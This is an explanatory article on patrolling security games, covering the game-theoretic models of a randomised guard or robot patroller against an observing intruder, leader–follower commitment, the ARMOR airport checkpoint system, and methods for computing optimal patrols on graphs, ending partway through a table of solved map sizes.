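# Patrolling security games and their assumptions about the attacker

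## What a patrolling game is

A patrolling security game is a model from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One player, the patroller or defender, moves through an area indefinitely. The other, the attacker or intruder, chooses whether, when and where to strike, and may first watch the patroller for any length of time. Computer scientists at the Politecnico di Milano developed the model between 2009 and 2012, mainly to work out how a guard robot should move about a building, though it also applies to human guards.

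Suppose one guard patrols a small museum at night. It has three rooms in a row, A, B and C, and she walks constantly, taking a minute to get from one room to the next. A thief hiding outside needs three minutes in a room to take the painting off the wall, and the guard catches him if she walks in at any point up to the end of the third minute. If she walks back and forth (A, B, C, B, A), she returns to room A every four minutes, so a thief who enters A as she leaves can finish with a minute to spare.

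Now suppose that the guard tosses a coin each time she reaches the middle room to decide between A and C. A thief who enters A just after she leaves has a one-half chance of being caught, because she may turn round in B and find him after two minutes. He does no better by choosing room C or another moment. The guard cannot raise his risk above one half. In the three minutes after she leaves an end room, she has time to visit one of the two end rooms but not both. Her chances of catching a thief in A and of catching one in C therefore add up to one, and the thief chooses the room where the chance is smaller. Room B is already protected, since she is never away from it for more than two minutes.

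In the general model, the map is a graph, a set of points joined by lines or arrows. The points are places, and the lines or arrows are the moves that the patroller can make in one turn. Some places are targets, which have a value and which the attacker can strike. The rest, such as corridors and stairs, matter only because the patroller has to pass through them. Each target has an attack duration, often called the penetration time, which is the number of turns that the attacker must stay there without the patroller visiting in order to succeed. The capture probability is the chance that the patroller reaches the attacked target before the attack is complete. In the museum, it is zero for the fixed walk and one half for the coin. A mixed strategy leaves some choices to chance, with set odds.

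### Patrols with and without an adversary

Much of the research on patrols involves no attacker. In this regular (or non-adversarial) patrolling, the aim is to keep the gaps between visits short. The usual measure is idleness, which *Recent Trends in Robotic Patrolling* (Basilico, 2022) defines as the delay between one visit to a target and the next. By this measure, the museum guard does better walking back and forth than tossing a coin. Walking back and forth, she leaves no room unvisited for more than four minutes. With the coin, she still visits room A every four minutes on average, but she sometimes stays away for eight or ten. However, the back-and-forth patrol is useless against a thief who watches it.

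*Multi-Robot Perimeter Patrol in Adversarial Settings* (Agmon, Kraus and Kaminka, 2008) gives the example of four robots circling a closed 100-metre fence at one metre per second. A robot passes every point every 25 seconds, which is the best possible frequency. But an intruder who needs 20 seconds to get through can start just behind a robot and succeed every time. The paper therefore proposes that the robots turn back at random.

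Average gaps can also mislead in the other direction when the patrol is random. *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (Klaška, Musil and colleagues, 2022) compares two patrols of two neighbouring targets. In one, the patroller alternates between the targets. In the other, she stays where she is with probability 0.99 each turn and crosses over with probability 0.01. The average time between two visits to a target is two turns under both patrols. Under the second, however, the target she is not at waits 100 turns on average for her to arrive, and this wait is what matters to an attacker who can see where she is.

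In adversarial patrolling, a patrol is judged by how it fares against an attacker who looks for its weakest moment. Police patrol research, which began in the 1970s, mostly left out such an attacker. Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues (2026) recount in *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* that the early studies took the crime rate of each place as known, and they object that an intelligent attacker may respond to the patrol itself. The two kinds of patrolling still overlap. If a guard's fixed route returns to every target within the time an attack there takes, no attacker can succeed, and finding such a route is a matter of keeping the gaps between visits short enough. Klaška and colleagues add that the adversarial model also suits accidents, when a certain level of protection has to hold even if the accident comes at the worst moment.

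### What the two sides want

So far the thief has valued both paintings equally. Now suppose that the painting in C is worth 2 and the one in A is worth 1, both to the museum and to him, and that he loses nothing if an attempt fails. The game is then zero-sum, meaning that the museum loses whatever he gains. If the guard chooses her direction by tossing a fair coin, he should attack C, where he expects ½ × 2 = 1. This is his best reply, the choice that gives him the most given what the other player does. The guard can reduce his expected gain by turning towards C two times out of three. An attack then succeeds one time in three on C and two times in three on A, so he expects ⅔ from either room. Any other odds would let him expect more than ⅔ from one of the rooms.

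The players may value the targets differently, which makes the game general-sum. Suppose the museum's values stay the same, but the thief has a buyer for the painting in A, so that A is worth 2 to him and C is still worth 1. The guard should now do the reverse and turn towards A two times out of three. The thief again expects ⅔ from either room, but the museum loses ⅓ on average from an attack on A and 4/3 from an attack on C. The usual convention is that the attacker settles a tie in the patroller's favour, here by attacking A. This assumption hardly matters, because the guard can turn towards A slightly less often so that the thief strictly prefers A.

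### Why the patroller moves first

In these calculations, the guard chooses her probabilities first, and the thief learns them before he acts. Game theorists call this commitment. The patroller is the leader and the attacker is the follower. A leader–follower equilibrium (or Stackelberg equilibrium) is the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will choose his best response. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, neither player commits first, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

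In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues give a small game in which one player, the leader, profits by revealing her strategy. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader earns one more from top than from bottom. Without commitment she therefore plays top, the follower answers with left, and she gets 2. If she commits to bottom, he answers with right and she gets 3. If she commits to playing each half the time, he still prefers right and she gets 3.5. He keeps answering with right until she plays top two-thirds of the time, where she earns about 3.67.

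*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that the leader's payoffs from commitment are, as a set, at least as high as her Nash payoffs. In practice, the bigger question is whether the attacker knows the patroller's probabilities. The usual reason for thinking he does, according to Conitzer (2016) in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, is that he can watch her repeatedly and learn how often she takes each action. Conitzer thinks Nash equilibrium would arguably be the more natural solution if the attacker could not observe her.

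### Airport checkpoints

The best-known security games do not model a patrol in progress. In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began a trial of ARMOR, a program that chose at random where to put vehicle checkpoints and, later, where to send dog teams. Pita and colleagues, who built ARMOR, modeled the checkpoint problem as a leader–follower game. The police choose which roads into the airport to cover. Each type of attacker, from the amateur to the well-financed terrorist, chooses one road or decides not to attack. The game is not zero-sum, since an attacker may value the publicity even if the police catch him.

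In one example, police have two checkpoints to place on three roads, two of which are valuable and one of which matters little. A likely solution covers both valuable roads 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. This weighting makes a large difference in the model. In the paper's calculations for one Friday, three dog teams placed with weighted odds scored 1.37 for the police, while six teams placed with equal odds scored −1.47. These scores measure performance against the model's own attackers, not the direct effect on crime. Several arrests followed at ARMOR's checkpoints, but the paper does not credit the schedule with them because there was no controlled experiment.

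Game theorists call this a normal-form game. Each player makes a single decision without seeing the other's actual choice, and a table of payoffs describes the whole game. The attacker at the airport knows the 70 and the two 15s, but he decides without seeing which checkpoints are up that day or waiting for the police to leave. This may be close enough for a checkpoint that stays in one place for a whole shift, but it leaves out a thief's main advantage against a guard on her rounds, which is that he can watch her and act just after she has gone.

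### The robber who waits a turn

Gatti's 2008 paper *Game Theoretical Insights in Strategic Patrolling* showed how much an earlier model by Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues leaves out. In that model, a guard chooses a route through several houses while a robber chooses a house. Gatti considers three houses that are equally attractive to the robber. A robbery takes two turns, the guard checks one house per turn, and moving between houses takes her no time. At equilibrium, she picks each of the six possible two-house routes with probability 1/6.

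A robber who breaks into a house at the start meets the guard on four of her six possible routes. Suppose instead he waits one turn, sees her in house 1, and then breaks into house 1. She will not return on this route, because no route contains the same house twice. He can be caught only if her next route starts at house 1, which happens in two cases out of six. Waiting one turn cuts his risk from 4/6 to 2/6. The original model did not allow the robber to wait, so its equilibrium overstated the protection the guard provided.

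Gatti's own solution was to have the guard choose a house at random every turn, always with the same probabilities, so that the robber learns nothing useful by watching her. With three equal houses, she catches him with probability 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9. This is below the 4/6 that the old model predicted, but above the 2/6 that its strategy achieved.

The remedy works because Gatti's guard can get from any house to any other at once, which the museum guard can't do. Anyone who sees her leave room A knows she will be in B a minute later, however she randomizes her route, so her position always reveals something about where she will be next. Describing this requires the map and a game in which the attacker can use what he sees during the patrol.

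A patrolling game is in extensive form, meaning that it is modelled as a tree of decisions, with what the moving player knows specified at each one. Every turn, the patroller chooses a neighbouring place to move to while the attacker chooses whether to wait or to strike a target. The attacker knows where the patroller has been but not the move she is making that turn. The patroller does not know whether the attacker is still waiting or already attacking another target. Game theorists group the situations she can't tell apart into one information set, for which she must have one plan. The game has no fixed last turn because nothing forces the attacker to act by a certain date.

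### Where the model came from

*Leader-Follower Strategies for Robotic Patrolling in Environments with Arbitrary Topologies* (Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni, 2009) combines two lines of work. Agmon and colleagues modelled robots moving step by step around a perimeter, watched by an intruder who knew their scheme, but their model only covered rings where attack duration and value were the same everywhere. Gatti's model had houses of different value and a robber with his own preferences, but no map, and he left the extensive-form game to future work. The 2009 paper has a single robot on an arbitrary map, targets that differ in value and attack duration, and an intruder who may wait forever.

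Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni's longer journal article, *Patrolling security games* (2012), gave this class of games its name and much stronger solution methods. Operations researchers were studying a similar game at the same time. Mellor and colleagues trace their own work to a game that Steve Alpern and co-authors proposed in 2011, which is also played on a graph. In that game, an attack takes a known number of time steps, and the attacker wins if the patroller doesn't arrive in time.

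The attacker in the 2012 article can stay outside indefinitely, works out the patroller's strategy without error, and appears directly on the target of his choice. In their 2009 preprint *A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary Environments with Adversaries*, Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni describe the intruder in such models as "as strong as possible". This assumption is cautious in a zero-sum game, because a guard who limits a perfect thief to an average gain of ⅔ will lose no more than that, on average, to a clumsy one. It is less cautious in the general-sum museum game, where the guard relies on the thief choosing room A. If the thief enters room C by mistake, the museum's expected loss is four times as large. Basilico's 2022 survey lists idealised assumptions about the attacker among the common weaknesses of adversarial methods.

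## The patrolling game in extensive form

In their 2012 article, Basilico and colleagues represent the patroller's map as a directed graph, G = (V, A, T, v, d), where V is the set of places, A the arrows between them, T the targets, v each target's value to each player, and d the attack durations. Because the arrows have a direction, a map can include one-way doors, and an arrow from a place back to itself lets the patroller stay put. A 2009 preprint by Basilico and colleagues uses a map of 29 places, five of which are targets that take eight or nine turns to attack.

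The patroller detects an attacker if and only if she is in the same place, and detection counts as capture. The attacker has one attempt and can do nothing else during the attack. In the model, he appears directly on the target, which Basilico and colleagues admit is a simplification. It fits cases where a patroller can detect an intruder only while he is standing still.

### The line A – X – B

A very small map can show how the game works. It is the museum without the painting in the middle room, X, which is now only a place to walk through. The end rooms, A and B, are worth 1 each to both players. Each step takes one turn, and the patroller must move every turn. From A or B she can only go to X, so her only decision is at X, where she chooses between A and B.

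Both targets have the same attack duration, d. If d is 1, no patrol can stop an attacker who strikes while the patroller is in an end room, because a turn later she will be in X. If d is 4 or more, walking back and forth catches every attacker. The museum thief, who needed three minutes, falls between these cases.

### One turn of the game

The two players choose at the same time, and the patroller arrives at her chosen place in the next turn. If the attacker strikes B while she is in A, she learns of it only by catching him there, which ends the game. Since she never learns anything she could react to, her strategy can depend only on where she has been. It gives the probabilities of her next move after every possible history of places visited, such as A, X, B, X. The attacker's strategy similarly specifies, after each history, whether he waits or which target he enters.

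The attacker does not see the move the patroller is making as he strikes, and this lowers his chance of escape. Suppose that d is 4 and that she tosses a fair coin at X. If he strikes A while she is in X, she has two chances to find him, one turn later and three turns later. He escapes only if both tosses send her to B, which happens one time in four. *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Kůr, Musil and Řehák, 2025) uses the same line and attack duration, but its attacker also sees which way she has turned. He strikes A just after she sets off for B, when she has only one chance left to find him, and he escapes half the time. She cannot do better against him if she chooses each move based only on her current place.

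The 2012 article gives the rule for capture in two forms that differ by one turn. In words, an attack that begins at turn k fails if the patroller visits the target at any turn from k to k + d − 1. The formula for the capture probability gives her d moves after turn k, so it covers turns k + 1 to k + d. This difference can decide the game on the line. Suppose d is 2 and the attacker strikes B while the patroller is in A. She needs two turns to reach B, so he always succeeds under the verbal rule, but under the formula she catches him if she goes straight there.

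Later papers use the same count as the formula. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti, 2015) refers to the d turns after the attack begins. *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Brázdil, Hliněný and colleagues, 2015) applies the same count even to the target where the patroller is standing, since the attacker can strike as soon as she leaves. So on the line, an attack that begins at turn s fails if the patroller is on the target at any turn from s + 1 to s + d.

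### Outcomes and payoffs

The game can end in three ways, counting an endless wait as one of them.

| Outcome | Patroller's payoff | Attacker's payoff | On the line A – X – B |
|---|---|---|---|
| He never attacks | Value of all targets | 0 | 2 and 0 |
| He attacks and she catches him | Value of all targets | −ε | 2 and −ε |
| He completes an attack on t | Value of all targets except t | His value for t | 1 and 1 |

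The patroller gets the same payoff from a capture as from no attack. Basilico and colleagues chose this because a bonus for captures could make her prefer a gamble on an attack to no attack at all. On the line with d = 3, a patroller who tosses a fair coin catches half of all attackers and loses ½ per attack on average. If every capture earned her a bonus of more than 1, her average gain from the bonus would exceed that loss, and she would prefer to be attacked. That makes no sense for a museum, which wants to keep its paintings. A police force that wants arrests might prefer to include a bonus, so the equal payoffs reflect an assumption about the patrol's purpose.

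The penalty for capture, ε, makes staying out strictly better for the attacker than certain capture. If the chance of capture is c and the target is worth 1 to him, he expects (1 − c) − cε from an attack, so he stays out once c is greater than 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, the patroller deters him only if her chance of catching him is above 10/11. With ε = 2, the threshold falls to 1/3, so the fair coin at d = 3 is more than enough to deter him. The patroller's payoff then rises from 1.5 to 2, although she patrols as before. The 2015 model drops the penalty, so an attacker there loses nothing by attacking.

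The penalty also complicates the zero-sum case. When both players value every target alike, Basilico and colleagues set aside the outcome in which the attacker never attacks and treat the rest as zero-sum. This is exact only if all targets are worth the same or the penalty is zero. Suppose that B is worth 2 to both players, d is 3 and the penalty is 1. In the zero-sum solution, as in the museum, the patroller turns towards B two times out of three, for an average loss of ⅔. But the attacker expects ⅓ from A and nothing from B, so he will choose A, and she can guard it a little more. If she turns towards B three times out of five, he expects ⅕ from either target, and her loss falls to ⅗ if he still picks A.

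These payoffs are all averages, so using them assumes that both players are risk-neutral. The 2009 preprint notes that a risk-averse patroller would need a payoff function that is concave in the preserved value.

### Making an endless game finite

A game with no last turn suits round-the-clock guarding, where one shift follows another or a robot runs for months. For a single ranger on an eight-hour shift, a game with a fixed end is sufficient, according to Kůr and colleagues. But a complete strategy for an endless game needs move probabilities for every possible history, and histories have no maximum length. Even on the line, the number of histories doubles each time the patroller leaves X.

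Basilico and colleagues deal with this by letting her odds depend only on the last l places she has visited, including the one she is in.

- With l = 0, she uses the same odds wherever she is. Gatti's guard, who could reach any house at once, patrolled like this. On the line it is impossible, because the moves open to her at A and at X are different.
- With l = 1, only her current place matters, and this is a memoryless patrol. On the line it comes down to one number, the probability p of turning towards A when she is at X.
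- With l = 2, she also remembers at X which end she has come from, so she can use different odds in the two cases. Walking back and forth requires this much memory.

A larger l never hurts the patroller, because she can ignore the extra history. But the number of histories grows quickly with l. On a map of 29 places, there are 29 histories for l = 1, up to 841 for l = 2, and up to 24,389 for l = 3.

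The limit on her memory also simplifies the attacker's problem. Her chances of reaching each target over the next few turns depend only on the last l places she visited and their order, so he gains nothing by remembering more than she does. Basilico and colleagues call his plan "enter-when" if he waits until the patroller has just followed history h, then enters target t. His only other option is to stay out forever. On the line with l = 1, he can combine two targets with three places, which gives him seven options including staying out. The patroller picks p. Each player now makes a single choice, so the endless game has become a strategic-form game, and where she starts no longer matters.

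The reduction has a flaw, because an enter-when plan is useful to the attacker only if the patroller reaches the place it names. If she went only between A and X, an attacker who planned to strike when she was in B would wait for ever. Yet a calculation that only compares his options can choose such a plan as his best reply. Basilico and colleagues give an example on their own map, in which the computed attacker waits for the patroller to reach a place that she never visits in the long run. This can happen when one patroller cannot protect every target and gives up the less valuable ones. They call these strategies inconsistent and discard them.

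A deeper problem with l is that in some games no finite value is enough for the best patrol. Both the 2009 preprint and the 2012 article appeal to general game theory to claim that beyond some finite l, remembering more places brings no further gain, but Brázdil and colleagues prove this false. In their counterexample, the patroller can move directly between any two of five targets, two of which take two turns to attack and three of which take three. Her best patrol uses two rotations, one through the pair and one through the trio. Every turn she tosses a fair coin to pick a rotation and visits the next target in it, and she catches any attack at least half the time. She has to know which target comes next in each rotation, but she can't always work this out from the last l places she visited. If the coin has picked the pair l times in a row, those places include none of the trio, so she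 can't tell which of the three to visit next.

The same paper proves that a best patrol always exists, and that a patroller with finite memory can get as close to it as she likes if she can use that memory for things other than a list of recent places. Solving the game for a fixed l therefore gives the best patrol with that amount of memory, which may be worse than the best patrol overall.

### Whether commitment can hurt

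For a fixed l, the patroller never does worse by committing to her best strategy than by playing without commitment. Without commitment, the usual solution for games with hidden moves is a sequential equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which every choice must also be the best one given what the player believes at that point. Suppose the patroller commits to her strategy from such an equilibrium of the reduced game. The attacker's equilibrium reply is still a best reply to it, and if he has several best replies, the convention on ties selects the one that is best for her. She therefore gets at least as much as before, and another commitment may give her more.

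The argument depends on that convention. The 2009 preprint makes the stronger claim that even the worst leader–follower equilibrium is at least as good for the patroller as the best Nash equilibrium, but it cites a weaker result from von Stengel and Zamir (2004). *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* shows that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number except in games with coincidental ties, and compares this interval as a whole with the range of Nash payoffs.

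The stronger statement can fail on the line. Let d be 1, so that every well-timed attack succeeds, and let both targets be worth 1 to the attacker, while A is worth 1 and B is worth 2 to the patroller. The attacker is indifferent between the targets, so the patroller loses 1 or 2 depending on which one he attacks, whether or not she commits. Her worst result with commitment is therefore worse than her best result without it.

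How much the guard gains from commitment depends on the payoffs. On the line with equal values and d = 3, she gains nothing, because the fair coin is both her best commitment and a Nash strategy, and it catches half of all attackers. She gains against the thief with a buyer, who values A at 2 and B at 1, while the museum values A at 1 and B at 2. With commitment, as before, she turns towards A just under two times out of three, and the museum loses about ⅓ on average. Without it, she turns towards A exactly two times out of three, which makes the thief indifferent between the targets. At equilibrium he strikes A two times out of three and B otherwise, so the museum loses ⅔ on average, twice as much as with commitment, although the patrol is almost identical.

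The two kinds of strategy also often overlap in simpler security games. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows this for classes of normal-form games, which helps a defender who does not know whether the attacker is watching. In the buyer example, her odds are nearly right whether or not he knows them, but she can count on the smaller loss only if he does.

### Whether the attacker would believe it

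Basilico and colleagues consider the commitment credible because the attacker can wait outside and observe. In the buyer example, the guard can work out that the thief will strike A, so on the night of the attack she would be tempted to break her commitment and turn towards A every time. But she does not know which night that is, so she would have to favour A all the time, and he would notice and go to B instead. Her ignorance of his timing, which is a weakness in the rest of the game, helps her keep to her commitment here. This reasoning is much weaker if he can watch only briefly before he strikes, because she could then change her odds without his finding out.

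The attacker also has to be able to see what the guard commits to. Conitzer formalises this by grouping together the strategies that the follower cannot tell apart. The leader can commit to a group, but not to a particular strategy within it. This could seriously restrict a real guard. From across the street, a guard who enters a room and searches it may look exactly like one who enters and checks her phone, so she can commit to how often she visits but hardly to how carefully she searches. In the 2012 model, every visit to a target under attack leads to capture, so the care of the search doesn't matter.

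### Why the airport model does not fit

In the reduced game each player chooses once, as in the airport checkpoint game, but the methods used there don't apply. At the airport, the police choose how often to cover each road, and these frequencies determine how likely an attacker is to meet a checkpoint. On a patrol, the chance of catching an attacker also depends on how well he can predict the guard's moves by watching her. Suppose the guard tosses a coin once, at the start of her first night, and from then on shuttles either between X and A or between X and B. With d = 3, she catches half of the attackers who cannot watch her, but an attacker who waits to see her first turn strikes the other end and always succeeds. If she tosses the coin again on every visit to X, she spends the same share of her time at each end on average, but even a watchful attacker escapes only half the time.

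The enter-when options capture this difference because they make each attack depend on what the attacker has just seen. A table that pairs complete patrol routes with targets would leave it out, just as the older model of the houses left out the robber who waited a turn.

The reduced game is also harder to solve. A checkpoint protects a road in proportion to how often it stands there. On a patrol, the attacker escapes only if the patroller misses every chance to catch him during the attack, so the probabilities of missing him multiply. On the line with d = 4, a memoryless patroller catches every attack on A if he always turns towards A and none if he always turns towards B. At p = ½ he catches an attack on A with probability ¾, compared with ½ if the relationship were linear. The methods built for checkpoints rely on payoffs that are linear in the defender's probabilities, and a patrol's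 payoffs become more nonlinear as attacks take longer.

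## How the best randomised patrol is computed

A memoryless patrol is a list of movement probabilities, one for each arrow on the map. Finding the best list involves calculating how likely a patrol using a given list is to catch an attacker at each target and moment, then searching through the lists. Basilico and colleagues set out methods for both steps in their 2012 article.

### From movements to capture probabilities

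Let α(i, j) be the probability that the patroller moves to place j when she is in place i. The probabilities of leaving any one place add up to 1, and α(i, j) is 0 if the map has no arrow from i to j. Now take a target t with attack duration d, and suppose that the attacker strikes it while she is in i. It is easiest to start with the chance that she misses him. Let γ(w, i, j) be the probability that she is in j after w turns and has not visited t since the attack began. Then

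γ(1, i, j) = α(i, j)

γ(w, i, j) = Σ γ(w − 1, i, x) × α(x, j)

where j is any place except t, and the sum runs over every place x except t. In words, she was in some place x one turn earlier, had not yet visited the target, and then moved to j. Paths that touch t drop out of the sum because they end in capture. The probability that is left after d turns belongs to the paths that missed the attacker, so the capture probability is

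P(t, i) = 1 − Σ γ(d, i, j)

where the sum again runs over every place j except t.

On the line A – X – B with d = 3, the patroller moves every turn and goes to A with probability p whenever she is in X. If the attacker strikes A while she is in B, she is in X after one turn. After two turns she has either reached A, with probability p, or gone back to B, with probability 1 − p. If she has gone back to B, she is in X after three turns and the attack succeeds, so the capture probability is p. If he strikes A while she is in X, she has two chances to find him and misses only if she goes to B both times.

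| Patroller's place when he strikes | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | p | 1 − p |
| X | 1 − (1 − p)² | 1 − p² |
| B | p | 1 − p |

The attacker picks the smallest number in the table, which is p or 1 − p. The patroller makes this number as large as possible by choosing p = ½, so she catches any attack with probability at least ½.

No patrol with memory does better, because in the three turns after the museum guard leaves an end room, she can visit only one of the two ends, whatever she remembers.

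This argument holds only if she must move every turn. The 2012 model also allows arrows from a place to itself, which let her stay where she is, and if A and B have them, memory becomes useful. Suppose that she stays in an end room with probability √2 − 1 (about 0.41) each turn, and that in X she carries on to the opposite end with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71) instead of turning back. She then catches any attack with probability at least 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Waiting helps because the attacker can no longer count on her leaving the room where he has just seen her. But it helps only if she remembers in X which end she came from, because the best memoryless patroller leaves a dead end at once, as Duan, Paccagnan and Bullo (2020) prove in *Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance as Stackelberg Games*.

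### The zero-sum programme

When both players value the targets alike, the patroller wants to make her worst case as good as possible. Let V be the total value of the targets and v(t) the value of target t. The calculation is a mathematical programme, which means that it looks for the largest value of some quantity under a list of constraints. Here the quantity is u, the value that she can be sure of preserving on average, and the constraints are the equations above together with

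u ≤ V − v(t) × (1 − P(t, i)) for every target t and every place i.

On the line, V is 2 and both targets are worth 1, so u can be at most 1 plus the smallest capture probability. The best u is 1.5. Basilico and colleagues check only afterwards whether the attacker would rather stay out, which he does if he expects less than zero from his best attack.

The programme is hard to solve because each step of the recursion multiplies two unknowns, γ(w − 1, i, x) and α(x, j), which makes the equations bilinear. Without the γs, each capture probability would be a polynomial in the movement probabilities, with a degree as high as the attack duration. The γs limit every equation to products of two unknowns, but they add many unknowns. For a map of 29 places with five targets and attack durations of up to nine turns, there can be about 38,000 γs. If the patroller also remembers the previous place, there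 can be about 32 million, which is why the 2012 experiments covered only memoryless patrols. Basilico and colleagues roughly halve the number by stopping the recursion as soon as the patroller is too far away to arrive in time. On the line, this happens when she is back in B after two turns, because she cannot reach A in the one turn that remains.

The problem is still not convex after the polynomial is split into steps. In a convex problem, the average of two valid solutions is also valid, and a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. The line with d = 3 lacks the first property. If an attack on A begins while the patroller is in X, she always misses it at p = 0 and never at p = 1, but at p = ½ her chance of missing it is ¼, not the average of ½. The second property may therefore fail too, and a solver can then stop at a patrol that is better than similar patrols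 but worse than a very different one. SNOPT, the solver used in the 2012 experiments, looks for such local optima, so the patrols that the article calls optimal may not be the best memoryless patrols. The difficulty is not only in the solver, since Brázdil and colleagues note that on general maps even a nearly optimal patrol is computationally hard to find.

### Maps with an exact answer

For a few maps the best memoryless patrol has a formula, which gives an independent check on the solvers. Duan and colleagues solve the star, a hall with m rooms around it, when every attack takes d turns and every room matters equally. The patroller leaves each room at once and chooses the next with probability 1/m. She then catches any attack with probability at least

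1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

where k is d/2, rounded down. The line is a star with two rooms, and with d = 3 the formula gives ½, as before. With four rooms and d = 5 it gives 7/16.

*A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game* (John, Díaz-García and colleagues, 2023) extends this to rooms with different attack durations. The patroller more often visits the rooms that can be robbed quickly, so that her chance of catching an attack is the same in every room. Suppose an attack on the line takes three turns in A and five in B. The patroller has one chance to stop an attack on A and two to stop one on B. If she chooses A with probability p each time, the attacker escapes with probability 1 − p in A and p² in B. These are equal when p is about 0.618, and she then catches either attack about 62% of the time.

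John and colleagues also prove an upper limit, valid on any map, on the chance that a best memoryless patrol catches an attacker. If the patroller spends a share s of her turns at a target, she visits it at most s × d times on average during an attack of d turns, so she catches at most a fraction s × d of attackers who strike at random moments. An attacker who chooses his moment does at least as well. On the line, she spends at most a quarter of her turns in at least one of the two end rooms, so the limit for d = 3 is ¾. The true value is ½, so the limit is loose here, but it takes almost no calculation.

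### When the players value targets differently

In the general-sum game, the attacker may prefer an outcome other than the patroller's worst case, so the worst case no longer determines the result. Basilico and colleagues compute the patrol in two stages.

The first stage tests whether any patrol makes staying out the attacker's best reply, meaning that no attack, on any target at any moment, gives him a positive expected payoff. If such a patrol exists, the patroller uses it, since keeping every target is her best possible outcome. On the line with equal values and d = 3, both p and 1 − p must be at least the deterrence threshold of 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 2, any p from ⅓ to ⅔ works. If ε is less than 1, no p satisfies both conditions.

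In that case the second stage solves one programme for each of the attacker's options, where an option is a target and the patroller's position when he strikes. Each programme finds the patrol that maximises the patroller's payoff, subject to the constraint that no other option gives the attacker more than the programme's own option. The patroller then adopts the best of these patrols.

The line has two targets and three places, so there are six programmes. The thief is again the one with a buyer. He values A at 2 and B at 1, while the museum values A at 1 and B at 2. He loses nothing if the guard catches him.

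- If he strikes A while she is in B, he expects 2(1 − p). This has to be at least the p that he would get from B, so p can be at most ⅔. The museum loses 1 − p, which is smallest at p = ⅔, where it is ⅓.
- If he strikes B while she is in A, p has to be at least ⅔. The museum loses 2p, which is at least 4/3.
- If he strikes the room that she is just leaving, the capture probabilities are the same as in the first two cases, so these two programmes add nothing.
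- If he strikes while she is in X, the constraints hold only for patrols that never visit one of the ends. The museum loses 1 if she never visits A and 2 if she never visits B.

The first programme gives the best result, with p = ⅔. Basilico and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that some programmes have no solution, because no patrol makes the assumed option the attacker's best reply. If the middle room still had a painting, attacking it would be such an option, because the attacker would gain nothing there and could always gain something at one of the ends. At least one programme always has a solution.

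### Removing options that nobody would use

Many of these programmes are unnecessary. An option is dominated if another is at least as good for the player whatever the opponent does. Removing a dominated option leaves a smaller game with the same solution.

Basilico and colleagues remove from the patroller's options every place that lies on no shortest path between two targets. They also remove waiting anywhere that is not a target. If two equally short paths join the same pair of targets, and the first is never farther than the second from any other target, the patroller can ignore the second.

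The main rule for narrowing down the attacker's options concerns when he strikes. If every route that brings the patroller from place j to the target in time passes through place i, he does better to strike while she is in j than while she is in i. On the line, she has to pass through X on her way from B to A, so he should never strike A while she is in X. Duan and colleagues add that, against a memoryless patroller, he never does better by striking a dead end just as she leaves than by waiting until she is beyond the neighbouring place. This leaves two of the six options on the line, which are to strike either end while she is at the other. Similarly, he will never attack a target if another is worth at least as much to him and she is always less likely to catch him there.

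On the 29-place map in the 2009 paper, reductions of this kind cut the number of programmes from 841 to 18 and the average time to solve each from more than 30 minutes to about four. At those speeds, the whole calculation would take about an hour and a quarter instead of over 17 days.

### Skipping places

The second way to shrink the game is abstraction, which joins several moves into one. The patroller must walk the shortest path from one place to another without stopping or turning round, so the places in between need no movement probabilities. But the attacker can still strike while she is walking, and he can now see where she is going.

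A longer corridor, A – Y – X – Z – B, with targets at A and B and attacks that take five turns, shows both effects. Duan and colleagues' results imply that the best memoryless patroller tosses a fair coin at each of the three inner places. If the attacker strikes B while she is in A, she catches him only if three tosses in a row send her towards B, which happens one time in eight. If she instead walks straight through Y and Z and tosses a coin only in X, she catches any attack at least half the time. The longer moves give her a little memory, since she now keeps her direction when she passes through Y or Z.

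If attacks take four turns, the same abstraction produces a patrol that never catches the attacker. He waits until the patroller is in Y on her way back to A, then attacks B. She has to finish her walk to A first, so she needs five turns to reach B. The patrol with three coins would catch him one time in eight.

An abstraction without loss excludes such cases. It skips a place only if two conditions hold. The attacker would not choose to strike while the patroller is there, and even if she has just set off the wrong way, she is no farther from any target than she is when he would choose to strike. In the short corridor, Y fails this test because she may be five turns from B there but is only four turns from it at A. In the middle of a long corridor, she can walk some way in the wrong direction and still be nearer to the far end than if she were at the near end, so most of the middle can be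 skipped.

An abstraction with loss only has to leave the patroller able to reach every target within its attack duration. In the short corridor, she could skip Y and Z when attacks take five turns but not when they take four. Skipping them at five turns improves the patrol, but an abstraction with loss can also make a patrol worse. For both kinds of abstraction, a linear programme with whole-number variables, which standard software can solve, picks as many places to skip as possible.

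### How large the maps could be

Basilico and colleagues tested these reductions on three kinds of map. Open perimeters are corridors with a target at each end, and closed perimeters are square rings with a target at each corner. The third kind was arbitrary maps, mostly from a public collection of robots' surveys of real buildings. They randomly chose the positions of the other targets and the values and attack durations of all targets. They made five versions of each size and averaged the times.

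On the perimeters they stopped zero-sum calculations after an hour and general-sum calculations after 24 hours. On the arbitrary maps they set no time limit, so the only constraint was the computer's four gigabytes of memory. The table gives the largest zero-sum games they solved and the share of places in each that were targets.

| Map | No reductions | Reductions without loss | Abstraction with loss |
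|---|---|---|---|
| Open perimeter | 40 places, 10% | 200 places, 50% | Not tried |
| Closed perimeter | 44 places, 20% | 44 places, 30% | 84 places, 30% |
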